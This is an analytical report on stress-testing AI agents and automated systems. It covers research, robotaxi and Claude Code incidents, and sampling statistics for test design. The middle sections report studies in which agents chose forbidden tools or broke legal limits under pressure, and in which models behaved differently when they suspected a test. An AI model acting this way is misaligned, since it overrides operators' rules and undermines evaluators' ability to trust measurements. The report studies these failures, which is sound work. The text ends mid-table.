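Short runs predicted long ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost identical scores after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1 percent, but GPT-5 ended at 48.3 percent and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1 percent. Both would have ended at about 40 percent if every later pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first.

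About 80 percent of the damage came from occasional large errors, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points. GPT-5.4 made at least one in 14 percent of runs within the first two edits, and in 55 percent of runs within 20. A short test often ends before the first large error, and it can also make a harmful condition look harmless. For example, removing irrelevant documents from the workspace improved GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after 20.

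Microsoft, where the researchers work, cautions in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that the study used a simplified harness and little human oversight. A user who checked the document after each edit would probably catch some of the large errors before they built up.

One mistake can also make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that inserting errors into a model's record of its earlier steps lowered its accuracy on later steps. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Reasoning did not help in the 2025 conversation experiment, perhaps because the models there were guessing at instructions they had not yet received.

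### Many rules at once

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured how many simple rules a model can follow at once. Under each rule, GPT-4o mini had to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so all the rules were about equally hard and a program could check every replacement. The model could follow about 37 rules with 95 percent accuracy, or about 18 if every word in the text needed replacing.

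GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, but stronger models have limits too. Kutomanov's survey of earlier work describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which 20 models had to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68 percent of them.

Results under load depend on whether testers count the share of rules a model follows or the share of answers that follow every rule. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), the first measure stayed fairly steady as the number of instructions rose, while the second kept falling. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. According to Kutomanov, practically no answers followed every rule once there were 80. A model can produce this result while still following most of the rules. If it followed each rule 95 percent of the time, independently, it would follow all 80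 in fewer than 2 percent of its answers.

Instructions can also interfere with one another in ways that don't show up when each is tested separately. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed an instruction about the number of characters per line 99 percent of the time when it was the only instruction, but only 20 percent of the time when the researchers added five others.

### The same agents with and without pressure

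Length can also affect whether a model follows safety rules. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that padding agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of text made some models refuse unsafe requests more often and others less often.

Other experiments test whether agents break rules when following them makes a task harder. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs in computer security, biology, chemistry and the management of AI systems. Each job came with a safe tool and a forbidden one, neither of which had real effects. The safe tool always returned an error, so the agent could keep trying, give up or break the rule. In the runs with pressure, the agent also received increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, money or scarce resources.

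| Model | Unsafe choice without pressure | Unsafe choice with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" over 99 percent of the time.

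However, the runs with pressure were also longer. A run without pressure had one round of up to 12 turns, while a run with pressure could have 13 such rounds, and one unsafe choice in any round counted as a failure. A model with a constant 4.7 percent chance of breaking the rule in each round would break it in 46.5 percent of 13-round runs, almost exactly GPT-4o's result. This calculation probably overstates the effect of length, because a model that has refused once is likely to refuse again. It also doesn't explain the result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was 78 percent rather than the predicted 39. Sending neutral messages for the same number of rounds would show how much of the increase came from pressure.

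In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), eight models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, managed investments or set wages. Both arms of the experiment lasted 30 periods, but the performance target stayed fixed in one and became harder to meet every ten periods in the other.

None of the models broke a rule when the target was fixed. When it rose, they exceeded a legal limit on risky investments in 22 to 67 percent of their actions, and GPT-5.4 was among the worst. In the wage task, the rate of illegal wages ranged from zero for GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 percent for the worst model.

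All eight models paid legal wages for the first 20 periods, even after the target had tightened once. Five of them broke the law in the last ten periods, when the target of 2,200 yuan was below the minimum wage of 2,320 yuan. A harder target did no measurable harm while the agent could still meet it legally. In a third task, set on an online sales platform, rising targets made no difference for seven of the eight models.

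Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, also compared low and high pressure. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's rate of following rules fell from 71 to 55 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69 to 47 percent. GPT-4o reached its goal in 69 percent of tasks under high pressure, up from 61 percent under low pressure, so it did not simply get worse at everything.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found violation rates from zero to 62.8 percent across 12 models under performance pressure. It compared two kinds of pressure but had no condition without pressure, so those rates do not show how much pressure increased violations.

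### Objections to staged pressure

Critics can object that made-up emergencies are poor evidence of how models behave in real ones, and researchers have tried to address this by having people check the scenarios. Sehwag and colleagues used 54 reviewers, many with scientific training, and removed scenarios the reviewers found incoherent. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 models, raters gave the scenarios an average of 4.1 out of 5 for realism. Such ratings show that people find a scenario believable, but a model may not treat it as real.

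Jiang and Tang acknowledge that the stakes in their experiment existed only as text. This limitation matters less for an agent than for a person, because a deployed agent also learns about a deadline by reading a message.

A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, checked their written reasoning during hazardous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. They did so in 19 percent of single-turn episodes but only 6 percent of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 percent when it did not. If it suspected a test one time in five, its measured rate would be 36 percent, 3 points too low. The true effect could be smaller, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may be the easiest to recognise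 as tests and to refuse. It could also be larger, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of an Anthropic model, points out that a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in reality, because it thinks no one can get hurt.

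Researchers can check for both problems by mixing test scenarios with records of real work and seeing whether models can tell them apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) did this with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It warns that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because models rarely do high-stakes work today and may reasonably assume any such task is a test.

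The most serious objection is that pressure can change what the task means. An agent might read an urgent message from a senior manager as permission to make an exception. Sehwag and colleagues reduced this problem by stating in both arms that the tool was banned and what harm it would cause. Ling and colleagues used limits based on real laws and regulations, which a manager cannot waive.

An impossible target also changes the task, since the agent must either fail or break a rule. In one of Jiang and Tang's cases, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without a plane, and no train would arrive in time. The agent decided to book a flight when the request was urgent, but declined when it faced the same obstacle without the urgency. This comparison isolates the effect of urgency, but it is only one example. A fuller experiment would combine urgent and calm messages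 with possible and impossible targets, and make all four kinds of run the same length.

### Safety tests run only in calm settings

Like the two phone agents that scored equally on clean screens, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar results without pressure, making unsafe choices at rates of 3.6 and 3.7 percent. In longer runs with pressure, the rates were 12 and 78 percent. The extra length may explain some of the increase, but both models had the same number of rounds, so the test without pressure missed a large difference between them.

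Tests that ask a model to do something harmful can also miss problems. Ling and colleagues tested eight models on single decisions, and all eight refused when a user asked them outright to exceed the investment limit. When the researchers gave them only a target for returns, two of the models exceeded the limit more than 90 percent of the time.

PropensityBench blocked every safe route and offered a forbidden one in all its scenarios. Nobody knows how often agents face that choice in ordinary use, so the rates under pressure don't predict how often agents will break rules at work. If the choice came up in one task in 1,000, an agent with the average rate of 46.9 percent would break a rule in about one task in 2,100. A test of a few hundred tasks could easily miss that, but a company whose agents did a million tasks a year could expect about 470 violations.

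## Failures that appeared only in use

Researchers chose the stress in all of these experiments, so the results don't show whether systems fail the same way in actual use. Incident reports can. When a company explains how its product failed, readers learn that the failure is possible and that the company's checks missed it. They don't learn how common such failures are, because companies seldom publish the faults their tests caught. A company that catches 99 of its 100 faults and a company that misses its only fault may each publish one report.

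After almost any failure, an investigator can name a condition that the tests lacked. To show that testers omitted it for convenience, the investigator needs evidence that they could have included it but chose something easier.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, sometimes several together, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

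The cars could already handle dark signals by treating them as four-way stops, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 that day. In doubtful cases, the software first requests confirmation from a remote helper that the car can go. The helper sends advice but doesn't steer the car. The car stands still until the advice arrives, which normally takes little time.

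Waymo (2026) gave its timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, gives the emergency services' side.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark |
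| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service |
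| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the CPUC's definition of a stop in which a car needs outside help to proceed. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly gives the number of stops, more than 1,500, as the number of confused robotaxis.

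SFMTA counted 42 reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks many more went unrecorded because staff had urgent work to do. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the combined two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, but according to the other account, firefighters had already moved one by 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m.

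### Where the failure lay

Waymo blames a backlog of confirmation requests, which came too fast for the cars' helpers during the power cut. It had introduced these checks out of caution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that some experts first suspected the power cut had disrupted the mobile network and cut the cars off from their helpers.

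Waymo's figures fit this explanation fairly well, because most of the cars drove on once they got an answer, as they would if an answer was all they needed. But the company holds the detailed records. At a CPUC conference in January, it declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released the totals, but not the location or length of each stop.

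Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the standstill an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He also thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo's own timeline supports this criticism, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

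But operations and software are hard to separate here, because the software determines when a car needs confirmation and what it does while it waits. Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that just pauses in a busy lane until help comes arguably belongs at a lower level of automation than one that keeps moving or reaches a safe stop. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, helpers may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

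Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic signals, and a sudden rise in such requests now sets off an alert. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company described better training for hotline staff and a way to decide which problems to handle first, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). Waymo did not say when it would have enough capacity to ensure faster responses.

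### A queue that one car cannot reveal

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 30 remote helpers, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together the helpers can answer 60 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, the cars send 20 requests a minute, so a helper is nearly always free. During a power cut, they send 100 a minute, and the queue grows by 40 every minute. After five minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait three minutes and 20 seconds.

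| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after five minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | none |
| 50 | almost 0 | about a second |
| 70 | 50 | 50 seconds |
| 100 | 200 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

A small outage that raises the rate to 50 requests a minute causes hardly any delay. Engineers who have watched the system handle several small outages could therefore feel confident that it would handle a large one.

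Helpers respond late only when the cars together send more requests than the helpers can clear, so no test of one car can show the delay. A tester could drive one car up to a dark traffic signal a thousand times, and a helper would answer promptly every time. Ten cars at ten dark signals would get answers just as quickly.

The figure of 200 assumes that requests keep arriving at 100 a minute. But a waiting car sends no new requests, which partly limits the queue, as in a closed-loop load test. If each moving car sends a request every eight minutes on average, the queue levels off at 320 cars, each waiting more than five minutes. The other 480 cars then send 60 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can clear. The real queue could be longer, because stalled cars hold up the cars behind them and may cause more requests.

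The company in the example would need at least 20 more helpers to keep up with 100 requests a minute. If a software update halved the number of requests, the company would need no more helpers. Marking a blacked-out region can therefore help as much as hiring staff. KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. Outsiders can't calculate how many requests a minute those operators could clear without knowing how long each request takes.

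### Whether convenience explains the standstill

Although Waymo could not have switched off the traffic signals in a third of San Francisco for a test, it could have tested its helpers without any cars by sending them simulated requests at increasing rates, much as engineers test a server. Waymo doesn't mention such a test in its published accounts, so it is unclear whether the company skipped it or ran it at too low a rate.

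Waymo's explanation suggests that its evidence was out of date. The checks had suited a smaller fleet, but Fortune reported that the company was on course to give more than three times as many rides in 2025 as in 2024. Waymo needed to test the procedure again at the higher volume.

Waymo called the power cut a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power all the time, so "this is not an edge case". Both descriptions may be fair, because power cuts are common in California but this one was very large and hit a much larger fleet than earlier ones had.

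Part of the failure had already happened in use on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during an emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo could have learned from that incident, without a better test, that its hotline could fail in an emergency.

No one could have predicted the standstill from Waymo's crash record either. The company says its cars have 88 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but a crash rate does not include cars that stop and block a street. The disengagement reports left out trips made under deployment permits.

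Cruise's cars came to a similar standstill in 2023. By the time the CPUC approved expanded services for both companies on 10 August (CPUC, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026), city officials had already flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis coming to a halt. The next night, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said that a large music festival elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile network and delayed communication with its cars.

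By that account, the bottleneck was the connection to the cars, not the number of helpers. In both incidents, many cars depended on one shared resource that worked well on ordinary days. Convenient test conditions are a more plausible explanation for Cruise's failure, because engineers can slow a car's connection on purpose and festival dates are published. But the account comes from Cruise and doesn't show which tests the company had run.

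### What regulators did in 2026

The California DMV was already rewriting its rules when the power failed. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final version in April. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. The rules also set standards for training and licensing remote staff. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

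Both time limits matter most when a company is busiest, so measuring response times only on quiet days will teach it little about whether it can meet them. The rules also require 50,000 test miles at each phase of testing and a structured argument that the cars, software and operations are safe. But 50,000 miles is only about 60 miles for each of the 829 cars in the blackout area. A company could easily drive that far without hundreds of cars needing help at once, so it would need other evidence that it can handle a surge.

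SFMTA had asked for something closer to a stress test. It wanted companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with city agencies, on the road if the agencies requested it. Koopman also suggested mock disaster drills. The CPUC's proposed decision of September 2026 covers administrative matters such as exemptions, suspended permits and airports, but has no section on disaster planning. The proceeding remains open.

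A new state law, SB 1246, requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a US driving licence, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. City supervisors had objected that some of Waymo's helpers were in the Philippines, but Waymo said their location had made no difference in the power cut. In the invented example, moving the 30 helpers to another country would not shorten the queue.

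Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The mayor wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He also mentioned reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

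Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches. Any estimate of how often crowds cause a standstill should include such successes, but they attract much less attention than the failures.

A company can also keep its cars out of conditions they can't yet handle. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Days later, it announced another pause before more storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing service works for forecast storms, but not for an earthquake or a sudden power cut.

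### Claude Code sessions that had been idle for an hour

Failures can also depend on a condition unrelated to crowds or overload. Anthropic's agent Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each change. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released an update to make resuming a session after a break cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then keep new reasoning as usual.

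Because of a coding error, the program kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. Claude continued to work but increasingly lost track of why it had done things. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the fix to 10 April.

The update had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and a trial by Anthropic's own staff. To notice the fault, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue for several turns on a task that depended on the earlier reasoning. An automated test that starts a new session and runs without a pause would miss it. Testers may have left out the idle hour because waiting is inconvenient, but engineers can avoid the wait by temporarily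 setting the threshold to a few seconds.

Convenient test conditions explain less about why the staff missed the fault, since people who use a program all day probably often leave it idle for an hour. But two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version meant for the public.

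A company's own employees are the easiest users to recruit, but they may not use the same version as its customers. Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It also had Claude Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when it could see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Two other changes made Claude Code worse that spring, and neither depended on an unusual condition:

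- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, so it knew about the trade-off and later decided it had made the wrong choice.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3 percent drop. Here the tests had lacked the right tasks, not the right conditions.

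The three changes affected different users at different times, so complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic did not attribute any of the problems to heavy demand.

### Claude requests sent to the wrong servers

Three earlier faults had made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a longer context limit. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this misrouting affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers changed the load balancing, which assigns requests to servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, the share of misrouted requests reached 16 percent.

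Load balancing operates at all levels of demand, so the change does not mean that the servers were overloaded. Anthropic said that the faults alone had caused the problems, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that heavy load or demand caused none of them. The tests did not reproduce the way the live service assigned requests to servers.

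A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so the bad answers were concentrated among certain users. If all of a user's requests had gone either to the right servers or to the wrong ones, a tester who sent 1,000 questions over a single connection would have had a 99.2 percent chance of seeing no problem in early August, because the 1,000 answers would have counted as only one observation of the routing. Even in the worst hour, the chance would have been 84 percent. By the rule of three, the tester would have needed about 375 separate connections to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the fault at its early August rate.

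Average scores would also have hidden the fault at first. If misrouting lowered a request's chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, the overall score would have fallen by 0.08 points when 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. Even the larger drop is about as large as the usual variation between runs of a coding benchmark.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. These are better reasons than convenience for missing a fault, but the company could still have tested the live service through many separate connections.

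The other two faults depended on hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and a test on one family can miss a fault on another. Starting in late August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips corrupted some answers. A fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs for those chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Convenience may have played a larger part in the compiler fault. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of small automated tests. The example Anthropic published printed the compiler's results without checking them. Hearn also objected that the company's remedy was mainly to rely more on evaluations. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in more places, but an evaluation that scores whole answers can still miss a small fault if the model recovers from it. A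 test that compares the compiler's output with a known correct result would detect the error directly.

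## Choosing and weighting stressed test conditions

A team can't test everything that might happen to its system, but it can choose test conditions by a stated rule instead of by convenience. If it also knows how often each condition occurs in use, it can test the rare ones heavily and still calculate an unbiased overall failure rate.

### Listing conditions and their share of use

The first step is to build the system's operational profile. John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs, introduced the idea. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa describes a telephone service that forwarded calls and faxes. The testers allocated 500 test cases according to the profile, giving 85 of them (17 percent) to incoming faxes.

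In Musa's experience, somebody on the business side usually has the data for a profile, though teams often worry that they lack it. It may be in records of an earlier release, for example, or in the forecast that justified building the product. If nobody has the data, Musa considers a reasonable estimate far better than no profile.

Musa's profile lists the tasks users carry out, but the same task can run on a quiet server or a crowded one. TMAP's *Statistical usage, Operational profiles and Load profiles*, a guide for software testers, therefore describes a separate load profile of how many people use the system at once. A team looking for failures under stress needs a single list that combines the tasks and load with the state of the tools, memory and network. One entry might be a long coding session on busy servers with all tools working, which makes up 3 percent of requests.

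A list of stressed conditions based on the time of day or week can miss many bursts of demand. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents a public log of 10.31 million requests to OpenAI's models from a regional service with over 3,000 users. Chat requests rose during working hours and fell at night and at weekends. But more than nine in ten requests came from other programs, in irregular bursts that followed no daily or weekly pattern. Tests on weekday afternoons would catch the chat peak but could miss most of these bursts.

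The log comes in two versions, one with failed requests and one without. On average, more than 5 percent of chat requests to ChatGPT failed. When the researchers replayed the traffic on their own server, bursts filled its memory and failures rose sharply. A team that built its profile from the version without failures would undercount the conditions it most needed to test.

Request counts are also an imperfect measure of machine load. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed two weeks of traffic on a large agent platform. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6 percent of their daytime level, but graphics processor utilisation fell only from 74.8 to 61.4 percent. *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports that the average wait for the first token on three Alibaba services stayed below 2 seconds through a week of daily peaks. These hourly averages can hide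 short stalls, but they suggest that heavy traffic doesn't always put a system under stress. Where possible, a team should define stress by something it can measure directly, such as queue length.

Benchmarks can't replace records of real use. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared 2.2 million real agent requests with a public log and four benchmarks. The median real request had between 50,000 and 100,000 input tokens, compared with 100,000 to 200,000 in the public log. No single benchmark matched real use, so the researchers recommend combining several.

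Some conditions barely show up in a count of requests. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that sessions with three deployed agents spent far more time idle than working. A profile based only on requests would omit idle sessions, the condition that triggered the Claude Code fault. Incident reports and the people who run the system can help identify some of these missing conditions.

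Profiles also go out of date. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 over the year, and newer models displaced the most popular ones.

### Choosing when to test

Published advice on timing varies. Anthropic suggests running public coding tests at several times on several days to average out noise. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend testing for at least a full week, measuring at least daily and ideally hourly, with several repeats each time. In Musa's load tests, test cases start at random times, and the profile determines how often each task comes up.

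Testing on several days is easy, but testers may still choose days that suit them. A full week covers every hour of every day of the week, but it includes only one Monday, which may not be typical. Daily tests at a fixed time, like GardenBench's, always sample the same hour. Even hourly tests can mislead if they always start on the hour, when scheduled jobs may also start.

Testing at random times within strata avoids these problems. A tester can divide the week into weekday days, weekday nights and weekends, then draw several random times from each, spread over multiple weeks. The strata ensure that each part of the week is tested, and the random draw keeps the tester from settling into a convenient routine.

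Results from tests spread evenly over 24 hours still have to be weighted by demand. Suppose day and night are each 12 hours long and night traffic is 17.6 percent of daytime traffic, as on the agent platform. The day then accounts for 85 percent of requests, so the tester should weight the daytime failure rate by 0.85 and the night-time rate by 0.15.

A team can easily sample times in proportion to demand by picking requests at random from last week's log and running tests at the same times this week. A minute with 500 requests is ten times as likely to be picked as a minute with 50. This works for demand that repeats each week, but not for irregular bursts, which probably won't recur at the same minute. To catch those, a program can start tests whenever the queue passes a set length. These tests need their own stratum, because otherwise bursts would count for too much in the average.

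"Demand" can mean requests, sessions or people, and the choice affects the measured failure rate. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, the number of active users rises again between 9 and 11 p.m. without a matching rise in requests, so late evening counts for more in a failure rate per user than in one per request. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the largest 5 percent of sessions contained 56 percent of the requests, so a failure rate per request there would mostly reflect those sessions.

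### Testing rare conditions more often

A team that tests every condition in proportion to its use will run few tests under stress. It can run more, as long as it measures a failure rate for each stratum and puts those rates into the earlier formula for the true failure rate, which weights them by share of use. This is the stratified estimator. It gives the right answer on average for any division of the tests, provided that every stratum gets some, that the tests within each one are representative and that the shares are correct. The division does affect the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. If p is the failure rate in a stratum and n is the number of independent tests there,

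standard error = √(sum over all strata of share² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out which division makes this error smallest for a fixed total number of tests. Under Neyman allocation, the number of tests in each stratum is proportional to

share of use × √(p × (1 − p))

The square root is the standard deviation of a single test result. It is small when nearly every test has the same outcome, so a stratum gets more tests if it is common or its results are hard to predict.

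In the running example, 98 percent of requests are normal and fail 0.1 percent of the time, while 2 percent are stressed and fail 20 percent of the time. The standard deviations of the failure outcomes are 0.0316 for normal requests and 0.4 for stressed ones. Multiplied by each group's share of requests, these become 0.0310 and 0.0080. Tests are allocated in proportion to these products, so the stressed stratum should get 0.0080/0.0390 of the tests, or about 2,050 out of 10,000.

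| Stressed tests out of 10,000 | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error of the stressed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (in proportion to use) | 0.065 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.041 points | 1.3 points |
| 2,050 (Neyman allocation) | 0.039 points | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.045 points | 0.6 points |

A team that tested in proportion to use would need about 27,500 tests to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 10,000. The exact number of stressed tests matters little, since anything from 1,000 to 5,000 gives a much smaller error than 200 does. A team that cares mainly about behaviour under stress could reasonably choose 5,000.

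With Neyman allocation, the team would expect about 410 failures in the 2,050 stressed tests and eight in the 7,950 normal ones. The raw failure rate would be 4.18 percent, more than eight times the true rate. Weighting the normal and stressed failure rates gives 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 20, or the correct rate of about 0.50 percent.

Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the team is trying to find, so testers usually estimate them first with a small pilot. If 20 stressed pilot tests all succeed, the formula assigns no further tests to stressed conditions, even though the true failure rate could still be about 15 percent by the rule of three. Testers should set a minimum number of tests for every stratum and use a cautious guess at the failure rate wherever a pilot finds no failures.

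The best division of tests also depends on their cost in each stratum. For a given budget, and other things being equal, the number of tests in a stratum should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per test. If a stressed test costs 16 times as much as a normal one, it should get a quarter of the weight it would get if costs were equal. An expensive condition therefore gets fewer tests, but under this formula its cost is not a reason to drop it.

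The estimated shares of use can become the largest source of error. If stress makes up 3 percent of requests instead of the assumed 2, the true failure rate is 0.70 percent, but the weighted estimate will still be about 0.50. The difference is five times the standard error under Neyman allocation. The team would then learn more from another month of logs than from another 10,000 tests. Musa's view that a rough profile is much better than none holds for deciding where to test, but estimating the failure rate precisely requires an accurate profile.

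### Giving each test its own weight

Strata work well if conditions fall into a few groups. On a road, the speeds and positions of many cars vary continuously, so there are far too many combinations to list. Importance sampling deals with this by giving each test its own weight:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ number of tests) × sum over failed tests of (probability in use ÷ probability in the test plan)

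When a test plan includes a condition more often than it occurs in use, each failure in that condition counts as less than one failure. In the running example, stressed requests make up 2 percent of use and 20.5 percent of tests, so each stressed failure counts as 0.02/0.205, or 0.098, and each normal failure counts as 0.98/0.795, or 1.23. The 410 stressed failures and eight normal ones add up to about 50 weighted failures in 10,000 tests, which again gives a failure rate of 0.50 percent.

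The method becomes unreliable when a few tests have very large weights. Suppose the testers are so sure stress causes the failures that they run 9,990 stressed tests and only ten normal ones. Each normal failure then has a weight of 980. About 99 times out of 100, all ten normal tests succeed and the estimate is close to 0.40 percent. The other time, one fails and the estimate jumps to about 10.2 percent. These results average out to the correct 0.498 percent, so the method is unbiased, but no single team would get an answer near it.

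The usual result also looks very precise. If none of the normal tests fail, the calculated standard error is only 0.008 points, and the 95 percent interval around 0.40 excludes the true rate. Testers can check for this problem by squaring the sum of all the weights, including those of successful tests, and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives about 10, so the 10,000 tests describe ordinary use only about as well as ten tests drawn directly from it.

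### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Fatal crashes are so rare that ordinary test driving can hardly measure how often they happen. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to compare their safety with that of American drivers in 2013. Those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

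| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
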